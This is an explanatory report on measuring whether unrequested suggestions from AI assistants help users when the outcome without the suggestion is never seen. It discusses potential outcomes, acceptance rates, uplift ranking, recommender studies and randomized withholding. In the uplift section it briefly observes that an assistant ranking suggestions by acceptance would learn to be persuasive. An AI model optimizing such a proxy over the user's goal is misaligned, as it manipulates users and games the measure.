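# Evaluating unrequested AI suggestions when the counterfactual outcome is never observed

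## What an unrequested suggestion changes, and what stays unseen

An unrequested suggestion is advice that an AI assistant offers during a user's task without being asked for it. Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to add a cache to a slow report, so that the program stores the finished figures rather than recomputing them each time someone opens the page. The assistant replies that the report is slow because the program repeats a database query many times, and it suggests fixing the query instead. The user agrees, and the report is fast by evening, but nobody knows whether the cache would have worked.

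The original path is what the user would have done had the assistant said nothing, and a redirection is a change from that path after an unrequested suggestion. The original path can differ from the request. This user asked for a cache, but building one requires reading the code that fetches the figures, so the user might have found the repeated query an hour later without help. In that case, the suggestion saved an hour but did not redirect the user. Deciding whether a redirection occurred therefore depends partly on a guess about what the user would otherwise have done, although the guess is fairly safe when the request is this explicit.

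Whether a suggestion is unrequested depends on how much the request had already settled. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that take the initiative, defines a proactive intervention relative to the user's current instruction: the system must introduce something the instruction did not entail, at a moment when it could also have stayed silent. Choosing how to implement work the user has already requested does not count. Repairing the query is therefore a proposal to do something else when the user asked for a cache, but it would have been one way to carry out the request if the user had asked only for a faster report. A timer the user set in advance does not count either, even though the system initiates the alert, because the user chose when it would go off.

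Software has offered unrequested help for decades. *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) counts Clippy, the old Microsoft Office helper, among the first proactive assistants and calls the experience of using it less than ideal. The products of late 2026 have access to far more information and can do far more with it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes an app, in research preview since October, that monitors the user's connected apps, sends a message when something needs attention and checks with the user before acting on their behalf. On 2 December OpenAI extended its "dots" to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide; according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, these assistants "find ways to help before you ask". Both are companies' descriptions of their own products, not evidence of benefit. When an assistant sends suggestions to many people all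 day, a pattern of suggestions that does slightly more harm than good could persist for a long time without any single user noticing.

### Mentioning, preparing and acting

An assistant can mention something, prepare something, or act, in increasing order of initiative. In the query example, it can tell the user that the query repeats, draft a finished repair without changing the user's code, or change the query in the program itself. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot detects on its own initiative that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and checks the store's price-match policy. It starts a refund request once the user approves, so that step is no longer on the assistant's initiative.

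*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale, called intervention depth, but puts preparing at the shallow end. There, preparing means gathering material without presenting it. Suggesting comes next, then executing without further confirmation. This report instead orders interventions by how much the assistant has already done when the user first hears of the matter. Neither order is a strict ranking. Tang and colleagues warn against treating asking, assisting and acting as a simple scale of autonomy, since a question requires effort from the user, a draft steers the user's choice, and an executed action involves permission and the difficulty of undoing it.

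How far the assistant goes affects what is being measured. If it has already written the query repair, the user compares finished work with a cache that someone still has to build. Part of any benefit then comes from the work already being done, and a ready-made cache would have provided that part too. Users also react to how far the assistant goes. In an example from Oh and colleagues, a developer may let an agent edit test code freely but insist on reviewing changes to the application. In their scenario study with 30 participants, trust fell sharply after a single intervention at the wrong depth, even when the outcome was correct. Whether the assistant had permission to go as far as it did is a separate question from whether the outcome was good.

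### Two potential outcomes, one observation

Statisticians describe the missing half of the story with potential outcomes, the results that one case would have with and without the suggestion. Let Z = 1 if the assistant shows its suggestion and Z = 0 if it withholds it. Let D = 1 if the user takes the suggested course and D = 0 otherwise. Let Y be the result, in the simplest version 1 for success and 0 for failure; for the slow report, success means that it is fast by evening. Then Y(1) is the result the case would have with the suggestion shown, Y(0) is the result it would have with the suggestion withheld, and the effect of the suggestion on that case is Y(1) − Y(0). What anyone can record is

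Y = Z·Y(1) + (1 − Z)·Y(0),

which equals Y(1) when the assistant speaks and Y(0) when it does not. For the slow report, Z = 1, D = 1 and Y = Y(1) = 1. The entry for Y(0) is blank.

Z and D can differ. A user may read a suggestion and decline it (Z = 1, D = 0), but still lose ten minutes or gain an idea from reading it. Another may repair the query without a suggestion (Z = 0, D = 1). The potential outcomes above are defined by Z because the assistant's designers control whether a suggestion is shown. The user's decision determines D unless the assistant acts without asking.

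In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) builds on a model he credits to Donald Rubin. He points out that nobody can observe the outcomes of two alternative treatments on the same unit, so nobody can observe the difference between them for that unit. He calls this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". The textbook section *Problem of causal inference* illustrates it with a patient, Joyce, who lives another four years on the standard treatment and would have died after one year had she received a new operation. Her records show only the four years she lived on the standard treatment.

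Tang and colleagues point out that when an assistant makes no suggestion, the logs contain nothing about whether the user needed help, whereas after a poor suggestion they at least contain a rejection.

Code, unlike a patient, can be restored to an earlier state. An engineer with a day to spare could return to yesterday's version, build the cache after all and time the report. This would reveal the missing outcome only if the code's response is stable over time and the first trial doesn't affect the second. Holland illustrates these assumptions with a light switch, where a flick seems to reveal both outcomes, and contrasts it with a fourth grader's year of arithmetic lessons, which nobody can rerun. He calls such assumptions untestable, though careful work may make them plausible. They are plausible enough for the report's loading time, because restored code on the same data should behave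 much as it did before.

The rest of the outcome can't be recovered. Few people would spend a day building a cache they have just decided they don't need, and the user, who now knows about the repeated query, would build it differently. Whether they would have finished a working cache by evening, knowing only what they knew that morning, remains a matter of judgment.

### What an average can recover

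Holland's way out, where nobody can rerun the case, is to ask about many cases at once. Writing E for an average over a population of cases, the average effect is

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

The whole method depends on the second equals sign. The middle expression averages differences, each of which is missing one of its two outcomes. The expression on the right needs only two separate averages, which can come from different cases. Cases where the assistant made a suggestion carry information about E[Y(1)], and cases where it made none carry information about E[Y(0)]. The quantity τ is the effect of showing the suggestion.

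Comparing success rates with and without a suggestion can mislead because the two averages come from different cases. Suppose an assistant speaks mainly when a repair is easy to find, and users in those cases would have succeeded 80% of the time without a suggestion, against 60% in the cases where the assistant stays silent. The comparison then shows a 20-point advantage for speaking even if the suggestions have no effect. If something like a coin toss decides when the assistant speaks instead, Z has no systematic connection with Y(1) or Y(0). The two groups are then alike on average before any suggestion, and the difference between their success rates estimates τ.

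Chen and colleagues measured such averages in a randomized study of a coding assistant that sends unprompted suggestions inside the editor. Programmers completed 12 to 18% more tasks with proactive versions than with an ordinary chat assistant, although more frequent suggestions cut users' preference for the proactive assistant by half. This is good evidence that the suggestions helped overall, but it does not show which of the finished tasks would have failed without them. Holland noted that when effects vary widely from case to case, even a carefully estimated average may be irrelevant to a particular case.

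### Four kinds of case

If each outcome is either success or failure, there are four kinds of case. In the last column, the cache is the original path.

| Kind of case | Y(0) | Y(1) | Effect | The slow report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescued by the suggestion | 0 | 1 | +1 | Slow with the cache, fast with the repaired query |
| Harmed by the suggestion | 1 | 0 | −1 | Fast with the cache, slow with the repaired query |
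| Successful either way | 1 | 1 | 0 | Fast with either |
| Failing either way | 0 | 0 | 0 | Slow with either |

The sorting comes from medical statistics. *A Model of a Randomized Experiment* (2019) divides the participants in a clinical trial into four groups: people the treatment would save, people it would kill, people who would die either way, and people who would survive either way.

The fast report fits only two of the rows. It may be a rescue, or a case that would have succeeded either way. How much it should change anyone's opinion depends on how common each kind of case is. Imagine 100 cases, of which the suggestion would rescue 12 and harm 5, while 60 would succeed and 23 would fail whatever the assistant did. If the assistant makes the suggestion in all of them, 72 succeed, and 60 of those would have succeeded without it. A good result therefore raises the chance that a given case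 is a rescue from 12% to 12 in 72, or about 17%.

A large randomized experiment on such cases would find success rates of 72% with the suggestion and 65% without. The 7-point difference is the 12% rescued minus the 5% harmed, but the experiment would not reveal those two figures. The success rates would be the same if the suggestion rescued 7% of cases and harmed none, with 65% succeeding and 28% failing either way. They would also be the same if it rescued 35% and harmed 28%, with the remaining 37% succeeding either way. The two rates alone therefore show only that the suggestion harms between 0% and 28% of cases.

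Peña (2023), in *On the Probability of Immunity*, explains that a trial's average effect does not normally reveal the share of any one type, and works out conditions under which it does. For example, if no case would succeed both with and without the suggestion, every success with the suggestion must be a rescue. Programming tasks rarely meet this condition. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) likewise presents the average as a balance of types that can hide large differences between individuals. The 7-point average effect may be enough to decide whether to switch the suggestions on or off for everybody, but teaching the assistant when to withhold them also requires knowing about the harmed cases.

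Software agents come closer than people to showing both outcomes, because an experimenter can run the same agent on the same task twice. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, did so with a critic, a small model that monitored an agent's work and intervened when it predicted failure, either by undoing the latest action or by adding a warning. They counted recoveries, where the agent failed alone and succeeded with the critic, and disruptions, where the reverse happened. Let p be the agent's failure rate when it works alone, r the share of those failures that the critic turns into successes, and d the share of the agent's successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is then

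p·r − (1 − p)·d,

which is positive only if p is greater than d/(r + d). The two denominators agree with an argument in *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022), a paper on the statistician of that name: a beneficial treatment acts on people who would otherwise have died, and a harmful one on people who would otherwise have lived. The same critic can accordingly help where failure is common and do damage where it is rare.

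In a pilot on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, one agent failed about 89% of the time by itself. With r at roughly 12% and d at roughly 56%, the break-even failure rate was about 82%, so the formula predicted a gain. The full run of 202 tasks showed a statistically significant gain of 2.8 points. On HotPotQA, a question-answering benchmark, another agent dropped from 64% success to 38.5% under the least damaging version of the critic. Across the agents, the critic scored 0.94 at telling failing runs from successful ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so bad predictions do not explain the drop. These agents are not people weighing advice, and their runs vary by chance, so a task that fails once and succeeds once may have flipped by luck. Luck inflates both recoveries and disruptions, but it should roughly cancel out of the net change.

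Much of what an assistant might bring up unasked lacks a definition of success as fixed as a benchmark's, or even one as clear as "fast by evening." *When Should the Agent Speak?*, An's survey of intervention timing, contrasts open-ended assistance, where researchers share no validated short-term outcome, with mobile health, where they already randomize when an app prompts its user and check each prompt against such an outcome.

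## Choosing the comparison and the outcome, and why acceptance is a poor measure

The effect of showing a suggestion is a difference between two averages, and its size depends on what the assistant does when it withholds the suggestion, which result counts as success, when evaluators check for it and which drawbacks they subtract. Evaluators who make these choices after seeing the results can often find a combination in which the suggestion appears to have helped, so the choices belong in a plan written before any data are collected.

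### What to compare the suggestion with

Silence is the obvious comparison, but a suggestion can also be compared with other things the assistant could have done. An assistant that notices the repeated query could build the cache as asked and mention the query afterwards, or ask whether the user knows why the report is slow. It could also suggest a different remedy, such as a database index, which lets the database find the right rows without reading all of them. The success rates below are invented.

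| What the assistant does | Success by evening | What the suggestion's lead over it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests repairing the query | 74% | – |
| Builds the cache and says nothing | 60% | Whether raising the matter helps at all |
| Builds the cache, then mentions the query | 70% | Whether raising it before the work beats raising it after |
| Asks whether the user knows why the report is slow | 72% | Whether a proposal adds anything to making the user look |
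| Suggests an index instead | 75% | Whether this is the better advice |

The suggestion does 14 points better than silence, 4 better than a later mention, 2 better than a question, and 1 worse than the index. The results differ because Y(0) means something different in each row. A manager deciding whether to switch the feature on needs the comparison with silence, while a designer who has already decided that the assistant will raise the matter in some form needs one of the others. If the question does almost as well as the proposal, most of the benefit comes from getting the user to look at the query, and the assistant could let the user choose the remedy.

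*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) fits a model of viewing choices to data from two million Netflix users and uses it to predict what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender. The model predicts that viewing would fall by 16% with random recommendations, by 12% with a list of popular titles, and by 4% with matrix factorization, an older method that Netflix used ten years earlier. The recommender's estimated value therefore depends on which alternative it is compared with, and none of these three estimates measures its value against a page with no recommendations.

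Field experiments also often lack a group that receives no recommendations. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a trial at Wayfair, a furniture shop, in which 95% of customers saw personalized recommendations and 5% saw popular products. Spotify ran a similar trial with podcasts on about 900,000 subscribers. These trials measure the gain from personalizing recommendations, which may be much smaller or larger than the gain from making recommendations at all.

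A comparison with silence needs to define silence, because an experimenter can hold back one suggestion or switch the assistant off, and users may behave differently in the two cases. People who know that the assistant never speaks up will look for problems themselves, whereas people who are used to its warnings may take silence as a sign that all is well. Holding back single suggestions could therefore make each one look more valuable than the assistant as a whole. Both groups should also receive the same amount of finished work, so if the assistant drafts the repair for one group, it should draft the cache for the other.

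### The user's goal, and when to check it

The outcome should be something the user wanted before the assistant made its suggestion. For the slow report, that might be a page that opens within two seconds and shows correct figures. The outcome must also be defined whether or not the user follows the suggestion. The share of requests answered by the cache is a reasonable measure of a cache, but it is undefined if the user repairs the query instead of adding a cache.

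Vendors have their own outcomes, such as hours spent in the product or the number of suggestions adopted. These can correlate with the user's interests but are not the same thing. Zielnicki and colleagues treat viewing as a proxy for the value of recommendations to Netflix, and they decline to make precise claims about the value to viewers.

Some suggestions change what the user wants. A user who asked for a cache to speed up a report may become persuaded that nobody needs the report, and will then rate the suggestion highly and the cache poorly. Judging both options by the goal the user stated before seeing the suggestion avoids scoring the suggestion by a standard that it created. If the change of mind may be valuable, the plan can list it as a second outcome.

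Measuring over a longer period can reverse the verdict on a suggestion. Suppose the suggested query repair takes five hours of the user's time and the cache takes two, but the cache sometimes serves out-of-date figures that take an hour a month to sort out. At the end of the first day, the repair has taken three hours more than the cache would have. After three months the totals are equal, and after six the repair has saved three hours. An evaluator who stopped measuring on the first evening would reject advice that saves time within the year. If the company drops the report after a month, though, that rejection would be right. The sensible period to measure depends on how long the user needs the result, and the logs seldom cover that same period.

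Outcomes with and without the suggestion must also be measured over the same length of time. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch at Spotify, which withholds some recommendations at random. When Spotify shows a recommendation, it credits a stream to it only within minutes or hours. When it withholds one, it waits two days to see whether the user finds the music anyway, because unaided discovery is slow. Each window is reasonable alone, but the difference between the two rates doesn't measure the recommendation's effect. Suppose 8% of users who see an album recommended play it within an hour, and 10% of those who don't see it play it within two days. The recommendation then seems to reduce the share of users who play the album by two percentage points. If 14% of the first group had played it within two days, the real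 effect would be an increase of four points.

Spotify also took its records of shown items from users' screens and its records of withheld items from the company's servers. About 30% of the recommendations the servers sent did not match what the screens displayed, because of delays and differences in how the app drew the page, so the two groups contained slightly different kinds of cases. An assistant's logs could have the same problem if they counted every withheld suggestion the software composed, but counted a shown suggestion only when the user was there to see it.

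### What a suggestion costs

Even good advice takes time to read, and much of the cost falls on people who never follow it.

| Cost | Who bears it | In the slow-report case |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Everyone who opens the suggestion | Reading a paragraph about the repeated query |
| Interruption | Everyone whose work it stops | Finding one's place again in a half-written cache |
| Review | Users who consider following it | Checking that the new query returns the same figures |
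| Correction | Users who follow flawed advice | Restoring the old query |
| Lost understanding | Followers, later on | Not knowing how the query works when it next breaks |
| Lost attention | Everyone, later on | Dismissing the next warning unread |

Interruption is probably the harm that logs miss most often. *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research that divides an interruption to a programmer into several phases: the programmer stops the planned work, deals with the interruption and then returns to the work. Rebuilding the context takes significant time and brings more errors and frustration. A log of when the user closed the suggestion does not cover this last phase.

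Suggestions can help the users who follow them and still lose time overall. Suppose an assistant shows one suggestion to each of 100 users, and each interruption takes two minutes. Fifty users open the suggestion and spend a minute reading it. Twenty of those follow it, spend five minutes reviewing the code and save fifteen minutes of work. In total, the suggestions save 300 minutes but take up 350, a net loss of 50 minutes. Yet each follower gains seven minutes, so a survey of followers would find twenty satisfied people and miss the time lost by the other eighty.

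A suggestion can also take the place of another one. Vlontzos and colleagues treat each slot on Spotify's home page as scarce, because recommending an album the user would have found anyway takes space that something else could have used. A user's patience with an assistant is similarly scarce, although harder to measure.

Whether a suggestion helps also depends on when it arrives. *Great! The Next Step Is* (Andrist, Bohus and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant that guides people through physical tasks such as binding a notebook. It uses recordings of an earlier version that waited for the user to ask for the next step. A proactive assistant could save the time between finishing a step and asking for the next one. If a user finishes at 40 seconds and asks at 60, a prompt at 45 seconds saves 15 of the 20 seconds available, or 75%. A prompt at 35 seconds comes before the step is complete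 and may lead the user into a mistake, so the researchers penalize premature prompts strictly. They chose these measures because ordinary accuracy scores understate the harm of errors. One wrong prediction among hundreds of video frames barely changes the score, but it can ruin the interaction. Because the figures come from replayed recordings, they show how much time could have been saved but not how people would have reacted to the prompts.

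### What the acceptance rate leaves out

Developers of assistants often have the acceptance rate long before they have a better measure. In the notation of potential outcomes, it is E[D | Z = 1], the average of D among cases where the assistant showed its suggestion. Because it includes neither the outcome Y nor any cases where the suggestion was not shown (Z = 0), it doesn't measure whether anything went well or what users would have done unprompted.

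Users may accept most suggestions even if the suggestions have no effect, because they were about to do the same thing anyway, or cause harm, because they trust bad advice. Suggestions with a low acceptance rate can still be very valuable. Suppose an assistant warns that a command will delete live customer data, and 95% of users have good reason to ignore the warning because they are working on a test copy. The other 5% may each avoid a week of recovery work.

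Online shops ran into the first of these problems long before AI assistants did. Judging by clicks, recommendations seemed to produce roughly 10 to 30% of sites' activity and revenue. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) illustrate the flaw in such counts with a shopper who visits Amazon for winter gloves, sees a winter hat recommended beside them and clicks on it. Someone shopping for winter gloves may well want a hat too and could have searched for one a minute later, so the recommendation may only have saved some typing.

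### How many clicks Amazon's recommendations caused

Sharma and colleagues could not switch off Amazon's recommendations, so they looked for events in browsing logs that resembled an experiment. The logs covered 2.1 million Internet Explorer users who had installed the Bing Toolbar and agreed to share their history. These users made 23.4 million visits to 1.38 million Amazon products between September 2013 and May 2014. Amazon's web addresses contained a code for the kind of link that had brought the visitor, so the researchers could separate clicks on recommendations from direct visits, which came from searching or browsing. About 30% of visits to product pages came through recommendations.

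For the clicks from one product to another that Amazon displayed beside it, they wrote

r = ρ(v − v′) + σv′.

Here r is the number of clicks on the recommendation, and v is the number of visits to the first product's page. Some of those visits, v′, come from people who might have found the second product without help, and σ is the rate at which they would have done so. Their clicks, σv′, are *convenience clicks*. The remaining clicks are causal, and ρ is the rate at which they occur. But nobody can observe v′.

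The way around it was to find products whose traffic suddenly jumped while interest in their recommended neighbours stayed flat. Take a book whose author appears on television. Visits to its page shoot up, and if direct visits to the books recommended beside it hardly change, the newcomers presumably had no prior interest in those books. In that case v′ has stayed constant, the convenience clicks have too, and any additional clicks are causal:

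ρ = (change in r) / (change in v).

The television appearance alone would not be enough, because it might make people curious about everything the author has written, and some would have searched for the other books even without a recommendation. The researchers therefore required direct traffic to the recommended products to stay flat.

They counted a jump as sudden if the day's visits were at least five times as high as the product's median, the previous day's visits and the previous week's average. The jump had to involve at least ten different users, and the product needed visits on most days before and after. This produced 4,774 jumps for 4,126 products. They then discarded about one in ten jumps because direct visits to a recommended product had varied over the week by more than 30% of the size of the jump. Among the remaining jumps, the causal click rate was about 3%.

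The last step was to compare this rate with ordinary clicking. Suppose a page normally gets 100 visits a day and 12 clicks on its recommendations. On the day of the jump it gets 1,100 visits and 42 clicks, so 1,000 extra visits bring 30 extra clicks and ρ is 3%. At that rate, the 100 visits of a normal day produce 3 causal clicks out of 12. The true share is at most 3 in 12, because some of the 100 visitors might have found the recommended products on their own, and those visitors should be left out of the calculation. With the real data the bound was about 25%, so at least three quarters of the clicks would probably have happened without the recommendations.

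The bound is valid only if people who arrive during a jump respond to recommendations as ordinary visitors do, and the two groups differed. Jumps were more common for popular products and e-books, and they drew more visitors with a strong interest in the product's category. Requiring flatter traffic also tended to select products with less interesting recommendations, which lowers the estimated rate. Leaving out the holiday season changed little, and the researchers found no sign of price cuts in a sample of 30 products. They studied only the list headed "Customers who bought this also bought", which Amazon did not tailor to the individual user.

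If recommendations caused a quarter of the 30% of traffic that came through them, they caused roughly 8% of all traffic. An experiment by other researchers lends this estimate some support. In 2012, a Latin American shopping site randomly withheld recommendations from some of its 600,000 users and found that recommendations raised page views by 5 to 9%. Sharma and colleagues expected their figure to be too high for the recommender as a whole, since people would search harder if all recommendations disappeared.

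### Later estimates

In *Split-door criterion* (2016), the same three researchers applied a broader method to the Amazon logs. They looked for any 15-day period in which visits to a product and direct visits to its recommended neighbour moved independently, rather than only for sudden jumps, and found more than 7,000. The causal click rate was 2.6%, against 9.6% from simply counting clicks, so again nearly three quarters of the clicks would have happened anyway. The finding therefore didn't depend on jumps, but both estimates come from the same users, shop and months.

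At Netflix, Zielnicki and colleagues compared the chance that a user watches a title recommended to them with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. On average across titles, 51.3% of the gap existed because the recommender chose people who were already more likely to watch. Another 41.9% came from choosing people on whom a recommendation has an unusually large effect, and only 6.8% from the effect it would have on anyone. By this estimate, recommendations caused about half of the gap. The model behind the estimate relies on the assumption that, given everything Netflix knows about a user, the remaining variation in what it recommends is as good as random. The model predicted the results of a separate randomized experiment fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86.

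The most recent figure seems to point the other way. Vlontzos and colleagues trained a model to predict how likely a user is to stream an item if Spotify recommends it and how likely if Spotify does not. Their system showed a recommendation only if the first probability was high enough and the second low enough. In a two-week test on millions of users, this removed 7.1% of recommendations, and listening to recommended content fell by 0.37%, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that about 93% of the original recommendations were already making a difference.

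That conclusion goes further than the test, which showed that Spotify could do without those 7% of recommendations but not that each of the remaining 93% changed what somebody did. The team set the thresholds partly to reach a target for how many recommendations to remove, and a stricter threshold might have removed more at no greater loss. The 93% also can't contradict the Amazon figure, because it is a share of recommendations shown, most of which may have led to no stream at all, whereas the Amazon figure is a share of clicks.

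None of these percentages carries over to an AI assistant. A user who asks for a cache already has a plan in mind, and is probably less likely to fix the query unprompted than a glove buyer is to look at hats. But many programmers would run the tests before saving the code even if the assistant didn't suggest it.

### Ranking by uplift

Instead of choosing suggestions by how likely they are to be accepted, an assistant could choose them by uplift, the part of an outcome that a suggestion caused. *Uplift-based Evaluation and Optimization of Recommenders* (Sato, Singh and colleagues, 2019) applied uplift to recommenders by sorting pairs of users and items into the same four kinds of case as for the slow report, with a purchase in place of success. In the paper's terms, a purchase that happens only because of the recommendation is a *true uplift*, one that would happen either way is a *false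 uplift*, one that the recommendation prevents is a *true drop*, and no purchase either way is a *false drop*. A system trained to predict purchases will recommend false-uplift items because its predictions for them are nearly always right, even though the user would buy them anyway.

This example uses invented figures to show how far the rankings can diverge. A coding assistant has room for only one of two suggestions.

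| Suggestion | Users who do it if told | Users who do it if not told | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests before saving | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| Check for a repeated query | 30% | 10% | 20 points |

An assistant that maximizes acceptance will suggest running the tests. With no suggestion, 100 users would take 98 useful actions. If the assistant suggests the tests, 90 users run them and 10 check the query, for a total of 100. If it suggests checking the query, 88 run the tests and 30 check the query, for a total of 118. The query suggestion therefore adds 20 useful actions and the test suggestion adds 2, even though users accept the query suggestion only a third as often.

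*Optimization and Explanation of Recommenders to Increase the Causal Effect of Recommendations* (Sato, 2020) gives a starker example with four lists of ten items. The purchases each list would add, minus those it would prevent, come to 4, 2, 0 and −2. Precision, the share of listed items that the user bought, rises from 0.2 to 0.5 across the same lists, so the list with the highest precision is the only one that would reduce sales.

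Nobody can observe which class a given pair belongs to, but averages can be estimated. Sato and colleagues take the items that a new system would recommend and split them into those the old system had also recommended and those it hadn't. In their example, users bought two of the five items that the old system had recommended and one of the five that it hadn't, so the estimated uplift is 2/5 − 1/5 = 1/5. This works only if the old system's choices were unrelated to what users would have bought anyway, which is rarely true. A second version of the estimate reweights the purchases to correct for those choices.

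For tests on live users, Sato (2021), in *Online Evaluation Methods for the Causal Effect of Recommendations*, starts from the usual practice of giving two randomly chosen groups of users two different recommenders. Counting purchases of recommended items alone repeats the old mistake. Counting purchases of *all* items, recommended or not, avoids it. Divide that total by the number of recommendations and call it T. Then

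T = τ + B,

where τ is the average effect of a recommendation and B is what the users would have bought with no recommendations, on the same scale. Random assignment makes B equal for the two groups on average, so it cancels when one total is subtracted from the other. It cancels only on average, though. Some people simply buy more than others, and with few users this variation swamps the difference.

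Interleaving reduces the noise by comparing items for the same user. The experimenter merges the two recommenders' lists and shows the user a random selection from the merged list. Each recommender's effect is the purchase rate among its items that the user saw, minus the rate among its items that were randomly left out. A variant takes items from the two lists in turn to keep the lists balanced, and weights the results because an item on both lists is more likely to appear.

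Sato tested these methods in simulations built from real data, where both potential outcomes were known. In one comparison based on film ratings, the better recommender raised the chance that a user would watch a listed film by 28 percentage points on average, and the worse one lowered it by almost 19. Users watched 30.8% of the films the worse one listed and 28.5% of those the better one listed, so the usual method of counting watched films would have picked the harmful system. In a second simulation, based on shop purchases, comparing totals required about 30 times as many users as interleaving to make equally few wrong choices.

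Interleaving would suit an assistant that ends a session with a list of ten possible improvements. It is less suited to a redirection, because it assumes that recommending one item doesn't change the user's response to the others, and a user who repairs the query no longer needs the cache. Comparing whole tasks between randomly chosen groups fits the problem better, although the results are noisy.

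A system that predicts uplift case by case also needs a score for its predictions. One common approach sorts cases from the highest predicted uplift to the lowest and estimates how much the outcome improves if only the top tenth receive the suggestion, then the top fifth, and so on. Two popular scores, AUUC and Qini, summarize the resulting curve in slightly different ways. *UpliftBench* (2026) found that they can disagree. On one benchmark, AUUC tracked the accuracy of the estimated effects but Qini did not. This pattern held in only one of three families of data with continuous outcomes, so it does not justify preferring AUUC everywhere. *UpliftBench* recommends matching the score to the type of outcome and the goal.

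Evaluators must choose the outcome Y before computing any of these scores, and that outcome has to be the user's goal. In a shop, uplift usually means more purchases, but a recommendation can cause a purchase that the buyer regrets. Similarly, an assistant that ranked its suggestions by their effect on acceptance would learn to be persuasive.

### What studies of proactive coding assistants measured

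Researchers have studied unrequested suggestions most directly in coding assistants, and they have mainly measured how programmers respond. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a proactive feature to a commercial code editor made by JetBrains, where two of the researchers work. Fifteen professional developers used it on their own projects for five days in May and June 2025. The feature offered advice on code quality after a developer gave the AI an ambiguous instruction, declined one of its edits, or made a commit, which saves a finished piece of work to the project's history.

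| Moment | Offers | Opened | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an ambiguous instruction | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After a declined edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |
| After a commit | 155 | 52% | not reported separately |

Developers ignored the remaining offers. "Opened" means they chose to look at the suggestion, so even the 52% does not measure how often they followed the advice.

Kuo and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to timing, arguing that people are ready for a review when they have just finished something but not in the middle of a task. That fits earlier research on interruption, and one participant likened the offers that followed declined edits to advertising. But the offers differed in more than their timing. After a commit, the assistant proposed to review the finished changes, and the notice appeared in a corner of the screen instead of beside the cursor. A developer who has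 just turned down the AI's work may also not want more of it. To isolate timing, an experimenter would have to make the same offer at randomly chosen moments. The response rates stayed stable over the five days, but the number of active machines fell from 18 to 8, so the later figures come only from developers who kept using the feature.

The study also timed how long developers spent on a piece of suggested code. They averaged 45 seconds when the assistant had started the conversation and 101 seconds when they had. Kuo and colleagues take the shorter time as a sign of efficiency. But timing stopped when the developer pressed "Accept" or "Copy", so the averages exclude suggestions that developers read and rejected. The shorter time could also mean easier suggestions or less careful checking. In the closing survey, 66% of participants said that the feature helped them finish tasks faster,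 but only 27% rated its suggestions as reliable. One participant described copying suggestions by hand, undoing the assistant's changes and pasting the code into the right place, which a log of clicks could easily record as a success.

In a laboratory study, Pu and colleagues had 18 programmers use three versions of an assistant: one that only answered prompts, one that also made unrequested suggestions, and one that did the same but showed its presence with its own cursor in the editor. Compared with the prompt-only version, the second version reduced the time people took to understand the assistant's responses, but it also disrupted their work and left them less aware of what the assistant was doing. Showing the assistant's presence eased both problems. Some participants felt they understood their own code less well and worried about maintaining it, and those problems would mostly appear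 after the session ended.

The randomized study by Chen and colleagues counted completed tasks, an outcome closer to the user's goal. But the researchers set the tasks and compared whole assistants, so the study doesn't show how much a particular suggestion helps people with their own work. The JetBrains study covered real work but had no comparison group, because every developer received every offer. It also collected no source code, to protect the developers' privacy, so nobody can check afterward whether the suggestions improved the code.

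## Withholding some suggestions at random

An assistant can withhold some of its suggestions to create the comparison group that the JetBrains study lacked. The procedure has four steps.

1. The assistant decides that it would speak and composes the suggestion.
2. The software logs the suggestion, the time and the state of the task.
3. The software draws at random whether to show the suggestion, and logs the draw.
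4. Evaluators compare outcomes between the logged moments with a shown suggestion and those with a withheld one, and ignore all other moments.

In the slow-report case, the assistant detects the repeated query and writes its advice, the software logs the advice, and a coin toss decides whether the user sees it. If the advice is withheld, the user builds the cache, and the evening's result is a real observation of Y(0). The software has to log the advice before the toss. Otherwise it might skip composing suggestions that it isn't going to show, and nobody could tell which moments without a suggestion belong in the comparison. The result of the toss should also apply for the whole task. If the assistant detects the same query 20 minutes later and the software tosses again, many users in the withheld group will see the advice.

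In shadow mode, the assistant performs only the first two steps and hides every suggestion. Evaluators can run it for a few weeks before launch to learn how often the assistant would make a suggestion and how often users succeed at those moments without help. They need both rates to plan an experiment. They can also test the software by adding the random draw while still hiding every suggestion. The two groups should then succeed equally often, apart from chance. But shadow mode never reveals Y(1), and comparing a month in shadow mode with the month after launch mixes the effect of the suggestions with that of any other changes between the two months.

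### Ghost ads

The method comes from online advertising. An advertiser can bar a random half of users from seeing an ad, but then doesn't know which of the barred users would have seen it. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) describes two older ways around this problem. One compares all users in the two halves, although the ad may reach 3% of them or fewer. The other shows the barred users a charity's ad instead and compares the people who saw it with the people who saw the advertiser's ad. This second comparison fails on platforms that learn who clicks on what. For example, a platform might show an ad for Louboutin shoes to people who visit fashion sites and an ad for rescuing sea turtles to people who visit nature sites. The people who visit fashion sites would have bought more of the shoes even without the ad.

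Their solution uses the auction in which the platform chooses each ad. For a barred user, the platform also runs a simulated auction that includes the shoe ad. If the shoe ad wins, the platform logs a "ghost ad" and shows the user the ad that wins without it. The barred users therefore see what they would have seen if the advertiser had not run the ad, including ads from competitors.

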